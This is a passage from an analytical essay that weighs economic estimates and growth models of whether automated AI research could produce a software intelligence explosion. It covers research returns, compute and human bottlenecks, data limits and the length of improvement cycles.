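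Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. According to Tadepalli, it estimates r at between 1 and 4 by dividing growth rates, the method that overstated the figure for chess threefold. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r.

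| Estimate by | Field | Central value of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
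| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models (counting papers) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The intervals for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Ho and Whitfill's intervals and the other intervals from Erdil and colleagues are 90% intervals.

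### What the data can identify

All but one of the central values in the table are above 1, which points to accelerating growth, but seven of the nine intervals include 1. The two exceptions are weak evidence. The SAT solver estimate relies on an indirect measure of progress, and the language model estimate falls by half with a different measure of research effort.

The estimates also overlap, so they provide less evidence than nine independent results would. Erdil et al. and Tadepalli both use the finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves about every nine months. If that finding is wrong, so are several rows of the table.

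Some of the likely errors have a known direction. Chan and colleagues point out that software and compute grew together in the years the data cover. Some innovations, including the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains only in large training runs. Part of the measured software progress may therefore come from having more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better post-training and tools for agents. Including them could raise r, and nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

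Even perfect records of steady growth would reveal only the ratio of λ to β. If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, a small λ with a small β fits the records as well as a large λ with a large β. Erdil and colleagues found an extreme case in Bloom's data on the American economy, where research effort and productivity rose almost in parallel from 1948 to 2014. Those 66 years of data are only about as useful as three years for separating λ from β. At the usual standard of statistical significance, they can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers made no difference to productivity. This weakens the case for using these data to show that ideas are getting harder to find.

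An estimate of r can indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how fast, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. For example, with an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months again, the first ten doublings take 103 months if β is 0.25, but 77 months if β is 0.8.

The equation may also fail during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in a year. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait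 for their experiments to finish. A later section covers Ord's related objection about how long each round of improvement takes.

### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all AI research. If r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

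The calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's central values for three fields of AI, giving 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software takes today to double training efficiency. A tenfold increase in pace requires about eight and a half doublings, and nine take 17 months.

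The weakest part is the value of λ, 1.40. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Both Ord and Tadepalli assume λ is at most 1, on the grounds that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. For the reason just given, the data can't show whether λ is above 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. Progress still accelerates in every case, but "about 1.5 years" is near the fast end of what these estimates support.

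The projection also requires software to become more than 350 times as efficient on the same chips, with r staying well above 1 throughout. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Assuming that nothing else holds research back is at least as demanding. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of chips for experiments could cut all their estimates of r by two-thirds, which would put every central estimate below 1.

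The projection is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would probably speed up at once, before any feedback began.

### Whether diminishing returns rule out acceleration

The growth model underlies a reply to Thorstad in the comments on Harris's summary, that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's own example of chips supports this reply. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, so the naive method gives an r of about 5, even though research productivity fell throughout.

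If the chips had been doing the research, an r of 5 would have meant rapid acceleration. Instead, the industry had to hire more engineers, and the supply of engineers did not double every two years. The figure of 5 is rough, because the naive method can overstate r and critics have challenged Bloom's measure of research effort, especially for Moore's law. Still, an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an r far above 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom's team put r at only about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether a feedback loop would accelerate.

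Thorstad answers that the burden of proof is on advocates of an explosion. He gives five reasons for doubt, only one of which is diminishing returns, and argues that together they mean advocates need strong evidence for the growth they predict. He notes that many advocates already include diminishing returns in their models. They can outweigh those diminishing returns by assuming that something else grows faster, but they need a good reason to believe that assumption. He also warns that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

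Thorstad's warning about compounding is correct but incomplete, because growth in the workforce compounds too. He says explicitly that his point concerns what a *fixed* amount of research achieves, and in a feedback loop the amount isn't fixed. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He asks for good evidence that rapid growth would continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and estimates whose intervals mostly include 1 fall well short of that. The same estimates also don't support a confident prediction that the process would die out.

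Thorstad's argument is also about intelligence, whereas the model is about efficiency. Ord observes that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no better. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But numbers may be a poor substitute for ability. Tadepalli points out that in a model like this, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The true returns could be higher than the estimates of r indicate if a small gain in intelligence is worth more than a great many extra copies, or lower if intelligence has risen much more slowly than efficiency, as Ho and Whitfill think plausible.

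## Compute, data and human work as limits on AI research

The growth model behind r has only one input, researchers, so in the model adding researchers always speeds up progress. Real AI research also needs chips to run experiments, data to train on and, for now, people to do the parts that AI can't. If the number of AI researchers multiplies while one of these other inputs stays fixed, that input may limit progress.

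If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous, the whole job is only ten times faster, and improving the AI further will not speed it up any more. Thorstad takes this arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and concludes that fast, sustained self-improvement requires removing every major bottleneck.

The calculation assumes that nothing can replace the remaining tenth, although researchers can often find substitutes. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models or stop unpromising ones early. Economists measure this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

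### How far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

σ expresses how readily companies switch from one input to another when prices change. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computation, and companies respond by using 2% more computation per employee, σ is 2. If they keep exactly the same mix, σ is 0, and the two inputs are like left and right shoes. What matters most is whether σ is below 1. If it is, a fixed supply of one input puts a ceiling on output, however much there is of the other. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

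Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the economists' standard formula to AI research. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, that compute stays fixed, and that the research workforce grows to L times its present size. The pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, is then

(½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L. The formula gives these results:

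| σ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. According to Forethought, the range of economists' estimates implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

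Even a fivefold speed-up would be a big change, but it wouldn't last, because extra researchers add almost nothing near the ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies directly. They start from the growth model of the last section but make research effort depend on compute as well as labour:

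Ȧ = θF(K, L)^λ A^(1−β)

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour, θ (theta) is a constant, and F combines K and L with an elasticity of σ. Once AI is as good as human researchers, L grows with A, as before, but K stays fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, compute is not a hard limit, and the condition is the familiar one that r exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If compute makes up two-thirds of the effort, r has to be above 3.
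- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of humans could produce an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and show how much computation per employee rose as computation became cheaper relative to staff.

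They did this in two ways. The baseline version measures experimental compute by the number of calculations. The "frontier experiments" version measures it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs. If the size of those training runs and the number of calculations available for experiments both grow tenfold, experimental compute grows tenfold in the baseline version but stays the same in the frontier experiments version.

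| Data used | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The baseline estimate of 2.58 means that researchers can easily substitute for compute. The other estimate, −0.10, is effectively zero, because σ cannot be negative in the model and the difference from zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

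The same history supports both conclusions, depending on whether one looks at the price of computation or the price of a frontier experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace staff. But training runs grew so fast that each frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Companies still devoted more of their budgets to these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

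The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. The crudest assumption, that every company used a third as much compute for experiments as for training every year, rests on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

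An error in this ratio would not affect σ if the ratio had stayed constant, because the method uses only changes. But the assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant across years, so the data contain no variation in the supposed bottleneck input. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their estimate of roughly zero "badly wrong".

The baseline estimate isn't robust either. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but pricing compute differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it. In the long run, the pace of research has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. The ceiling would matter less at first, because Forethought's formula puts it at about 300 times today's pace for a σ of 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings "inconclusive", which is fair. Randomised trials, which Whitfill and Wu hope to run, would be much better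 evidence. A company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

### Whether experiments have to be large

The two versions differ on what counts as a useful experiment. According to Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a crux of the debate is whether the important improvements to algorithms carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, a company with a fixed stock of chips can test many more ideas by running smaller experiments. Otherwise, its chips limit how many informative experiments it can run, however many researchers it has.

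Some evidence suggests that small experiments can miss useful innovations. According to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A researcher who tested one of these on a small model might have seen little benefit and dropped it. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments using scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of small ones. AI researchers could also work on improving extrapolation.

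A one-off improvement in extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck for good. If experiments a thousandth of the size became just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many, but the number would then be fixed again. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

Forethought argues from history that large experiments are not the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than before. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

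This counts against the idea that a shortage of large experiments has limited progress so far, but it is weaker evidence about a future with millions of AI researchers. When research needs two inputs together, only the scarcer one limits progress, and until now that may have been talented people. If a company suddenly had a thousand researchers for every large experiment, experiments would be the scarcer input. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that much of the measured algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs. If so, that progress may have continued only because compute was growing so fast.

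Forethought also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. If this is correct, both inputs double together, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is greater than 1. But the argument requires that experiments on models of a *given* ability remain informative. In the frontier experiments version, better software also improves the largest training runs, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same.

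The estimates of σ from other industries have two further problems as a guide to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an automated AI company might increase its research workforce a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, better researchers can get much more from the same chips.

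Forethought estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1, based largely on judgement. It considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible because abundant labour could design better experiments and speed up existing code. Within this range of σ, it says, compute would make little difference until the workforce had grown enormously. The table above casts some doubt on this, since with 1,000 times as many researchers, the pace is only ten times today's if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1.

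The paper puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, calling these numbers very tentative. It defines such an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. A smaller acceleration would be more likely.

σ could also change along the way. In an online discussion of the estimates, Whitfill agreed that it may not be constant, in which case an explosion could begin while σ is above 1 and fizzle out once it drops below. Companies might use up the cheap substitutes for compute first, such as removing wasteful experiments, and then find that the remaining questions require large runs.

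All these calculations keep the stock of chips fixed, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and observe that it is already operating. The loop could relieve a compute bottleneck, but not quickly, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. An explosion that depended on more chips would not be a software intelligence explosion, and would probably be slower.

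### Work that only people can do

An AI company could still be held back by the tasks its AI systems can't do, no matter how many chips it has. Tadepalli models this problem by treating AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which need a person. The tasks are complements, so a great deal of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Progress can then feed back into research by raising *capability*, which the model defines as the share of tasks AI can do at all, or *efficiency*, which is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

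If AI can do 90% of research tasks in unlimited quantity, all the human staff can move to the other 10%. Research then becomes ten times as productive as with humans alone if the tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Tadepalli instead uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, taken from a model of how AI would affect the whole economy. (Whitfill and Wu estimated a different elasticity, between compute and staff.) This raises the limit to about 370 times, because abundant AI work on some tasks partly compensates for scarce human work on others. The size of a human bottleneck therefore depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which nobody has measured for AI research.

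If only efficiency improves, research runs into this limit and stays there. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow while ideas become harder to find. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for a lack of it in the other. People always do some of the tasks in the model, but growth can still explode if the share of tasks left to them shrinks quickly enough.

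The efficiency condition is that r, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07, exceeds 1. The capability condition also requires a return above 1, but here the return is the number of times the human bottleneck's limit doubles when cumulative research doubles. The central estimate of this return is 3.45, so doubling cumulative research raises the limit about elevenfold.

This seemingly comfortable result depends on several assumptions and estimates. No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli infers AI's share of the work from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. He uses METR's records of how long tasks take skilled people to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to humans. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

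The estimate of 60% depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the work humans still do differs from what AI does only in length, but some of it may be a different kind of work. Choosing which line of research to abandon might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, and an AI system that can write code for a week might still choose badly. If a few such tasks prove hard to automate, the capability return will be lower than the trend would predict.

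Tadepalli allows for uncertainty by running 200,000 simulations, each drawing its inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. The median capability return is 2.01, well below the central estimate, partly because the ranges for two important inputs extend much further down than up. The simulations come out as follows:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
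| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency is more often the weaker condition, with the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency is actually improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

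An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he says explicitly that this is not the probability of one happening. The figure depends on the ranges he chose and how much weight he gave to studies that disagree by a factor of ten. Someone who trusted the lowest estimate of efficiency growth would get a much smaller figure from the same model. The data also come from years when AI did little of the research, and the measurements of different inputs cover different periods.

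The model also omits training and experimental compute, and includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. If experiments are also a bottleneck, an explosion has to meet a further condition, and 49% is too high even under the model's own assumptions. Other omissions could make the figure too low. The model would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, and it doesn't cover what happens if AI takes over the whole process.

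### Information that a system doesn't have

More thinking can't always replace evidence. For example, no system can work out which of two untested drugs is safer just by rewriting its own code. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, builds on this point to argue against an intelligence explosion. He says that intelligence depends heavily on prediction, so a system that can't easily improve its own predictions can't easily make itself more intelligent.

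He represents prediction by Bayes' rule, which says how likely a hypothesis H is after somebody has observed data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A system that follows this rule can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, P(H), but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without evidence. It can also obtain better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone soon stops producing improvements, and that further progress depends on hardware and data, which may become increasingly costly to acquire. He calls this "not a decisive argument".

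The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the limits are close. Today's AI systems are nowhere near perfect reasoning, and better software has been making them several times as efficient every year. They may still improve a lot before they have extracted everything they can from the data they already have.

A shortage of data is a practical problem too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new text will appear on the internet too slowly to sustain even today's pace of improvement. People may also struggle to provide good example answers for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this with synthetic data, such as solutions that models generate and a computer checks.

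This doesn't contradict Benthall. A theorem already follows from the axioms, so a system that searches for proofs isn't missing any information about the world. It is improving its calculations, which he allows. A computer can also run a program to find out whether it passes its tests.

When an AI system changes a training method and measures the result, it collects new evidence, as Benthall requires, but that evidence comes from inside the data centre. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test such changes rapidly and see which ones speed up their own progress. Data is therefore less of a separate limit on AI research, because producing more of it takes experimental compute. The limit largely depends on how many experiments a company can run and how large they have to be.

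The solution stops working when answers are hard to check. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Cells take days to grow, and a clinical trial can take years. Parts of AI research have the same difficulty, because the benefits of some changes may appear only in a full-sized training run.

Researchers also disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may be due to better data rather than better algorithms. If so, an automated company would have to keep improving its data to keep up the pace. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier study that implies most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. In that case, the same research that speeds up AI would also ease the data shortage.

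### Whether one bottleneck is enough

AI probably won't speed up every part of research equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some components until the others limit further progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where tests need little compute, as with code that runs finished models, and least where they need a lot, as with new model designs. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

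A company could easily mistake a growth spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion, because both begin with accelerating progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point. But the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

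Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed and say there are no good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate. Overall, they judge that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion that is consistent with the evidence. This is a modest conclusion, because evidence this thin is consistent with many outcomes, including a growth spurt that fades.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the other side. "Just one bottleneck is enough to slow growth," he writes, and he thinks some will probably remain. He is right about that, but in summing up he says that a single bottleneck would be enough to *halt* an intelligence explosion, which doesn't follow. A bottleneck limits how fast research can go, and the limit might be far above today's pace. If σ is 0.83, a thousandfold larger workforce would make progress ten times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the same workforce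 would only double the pace, and "halt" would be close to the truth.

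## How long each round of improvement takes, and where growth stops

A research team that could think instantly would still have to wait while a model trains or a factory makes chips. Generation time is how long one round of the improvement loop takes. It affects how quickly AI improves and whether growth could become infinite, as in some models of an intelligence explosion.

### Solomonoff's speed-up

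The simplest model in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time is the speed explosion, in which AI systems design the processors they run on. Each round takes half as long as the one before (2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on), so infinitely many rounds take a total of 4 years.

Suppose, though, that a factory needs at least three months to turn a design into working chips, however fast the designers think. The first four rounds then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also takes 3 months. After four years, processor speed has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting level. From then on it grows 16-fold every year, but it never becomes infinite.

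Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with showing that the infinity appears even if the rounds shorten more slowly than by halving each time. If the machines of the nth round are n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If the machines are only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit.

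The neat series is a later simplification of a continuous model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In that model, the cost of computation halves every four years while only people work on it. A project then spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists, and costs fall faster as the combined community of human and artificial computer scientists grows. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as all the human computer scientists have, the community becomes infinite in under five years. If it buys a tenth as much, this takes about 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth, more than 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and concluded only that a growth factor of at least 100 within the 11 years was very likely.

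### What infinite growth requires

In a continuous model, such as the growth model behind r, each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one, so the model leaves out how long a round takes. Ord shows how much this matters with the equation dA/dt = A², where capability A starts at 1 and time is measured in rounds. In the continuous version, capability becomes infinite at the end of the first round. If the gain arrives only when a round is complete, capability has only doubled by then, and it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four rounds.

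The step-by-step version grows enormously fast, but it is finite at every date. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. Singular growth is then impossible, however large the gain per round.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Then:

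A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity.

Infinitely many rounds must both fit into a finite time and produce gains that add up without limit. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.

Two of Ord's examples show that a process that never becomes infinite can be far more alarming to live through than one that does. Both start with A at 1. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. A is 620 digits long after just over two years, but it never becomes infinite because the rounds shorten too slowly. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. A has grown by only about 516 after a century, but it becomes infinite about seven months later.

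Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences found a related limit with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The model uses a reproduction number, R, borrowed from the study of epidemics. R compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. If R is above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. But if a gain takes a time τ (tau) to return as better research, the amplification rate can't exceed (ln R)/τ, even with unlimited research effort. A small gain can therefore grow at most R-fold per cycle. With an R of 1.5 and Burtsev's assumed delay of half a year, that limit is 2.25-fold a year.

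### Fast growth without infinity

Growth can be faster than any exponential without being singular, meaning without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that an AI system's capability rises 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It grows about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second. The growth rate keeps rising, but capability is finite in every month. Many economists' models can't represent this case, because in the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord argues that this intermediate kind of growth is the default once rounds of improvement take time.

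If each round takes as long as the last and brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential. Suppose each round takes three months, the shortest time possible, and multiplies capability by 1.5. Four rounds a year then multiply capability by about 5 (1.5⁴). This is very fast, but the growth rate stays the same from year to year.

Generation time supplies the dates that Chalmers's induction lacks. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as in his arithmetic, the time needed to reach it from human level is as follows:

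| Gain in each round | Rounds needed | With one-month rounds | With three-month rounds | With one-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 4 years | 12 years | 49 years |
| 50% | 12 | 1 year | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100% | 7 | 7 months | 21 months | 7 years |

All of these times, except perhaps the 49 years, meet Chalmers's loose standard of "within decades", but only the shortest would strike most people as an explosion. How intelligence is measured affects the table's figures but not the ratios between its columns.

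Progress could also be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord's example is AI that makes research ten times as fast and then keeps it at that pace, so each year brings a decade of progress at the old speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that fully automating AI research would initially speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, which is close to Ord's figure.

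### How long real rounds take

Many different loops can improve AI, and their generation times differ enormously.

| What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The technology for making chips | Decades |
| The supply of chips and data centres | Years |
| A model, by training a new one | Three months or more |
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Seconds |

Ord's example of the slowest loop is developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints circuits on the most advanced chips. Building more data centres is quicker, but takes longer as the projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between the decision to invest and the finished installation.

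Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists. The fastest software loops change very little, though. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds and try again, but the underlying model stays the same. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly, because the instructions are only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research.

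Training runs fall between these extremes. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach roughly nine months. Beyond that length, a company does better to start later with improved algorithms and chips.

The nine-month figure comes from a trade-off. A longer run does more computation by a given deadline, but it has to start with older technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in hardware, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten their runs during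 an intelligence explosion, and the recent lengthening of runs is poor evidence that they couldn't.

AI already helps shorten training a little. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. That takes less than a day off a three-month run. Shortening the run to one month would take about 110 such improvements, each cutting 1% of the remaining time.

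Model release dates are a poor measure of generation time. In early 2025 Forethought put the gap between leading models at one to two years. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Mythos Preview on April 7. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), the gain between them on the Epoch Capabilities Index would previously have taken six months or more. Those two months are the generation time only if Opus 4.6 did the research behind Mythos. A company can develop several models at once, and most of the work on Mythos may have been done before Opus 4.6 was finished.

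### Getting round the long training run

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. The concern is that if every new generation of AI needs months of training, research can't accelerate much, however good the researchers are.

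When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the same computation to train a more capable model, or train an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer.

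Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay when acceleration would otherwise be quick. In Chan and colleagues' projection of a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half, the pace doubles after 2.6 doublings of efficiency. By Forethought's reasoning, retraining would raise that to 3.6, about 40% more. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, retraining would raise that to two.

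All this assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all AI research when a training run still lasts 100 days and software progress is already ten times as fast as today. In a typical case, capability became infinite after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it, or 10 months if runs initially lasted 30 days. The ratios between these times are more informative than the times themselves, because capability can become infinite only if training time shrinks to zero. Forethought expects capability to reach some other limit first.

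A company can also avoid retraining for a while by repeatedly improving a finished model with further post-training, better tools or cheaper inference. Forethought leaves these improvements out of its retraining model and thinks they could allow a very fast rise. Chan and colleagues mention both workarounds but say it is unclear how far either can go.

Both would probably make the rounds much shorter, but a minimum length would remain. Improvements to a finished model are eventually limited by the model itself, and then a company has to train a new one. Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, so the company has to trade the length of a round against the gain it brings. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence. Even if training took only a day, the company would still have to test whether the new model was better than the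 last one, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists the rising cost of validation among the factors that could limit long-term growth.

### Where growth could stop

Even a loop with very short rounds stops improving AI when there is nothing left to improve. Ord lists six possible ceilings, from most distant to nearest.

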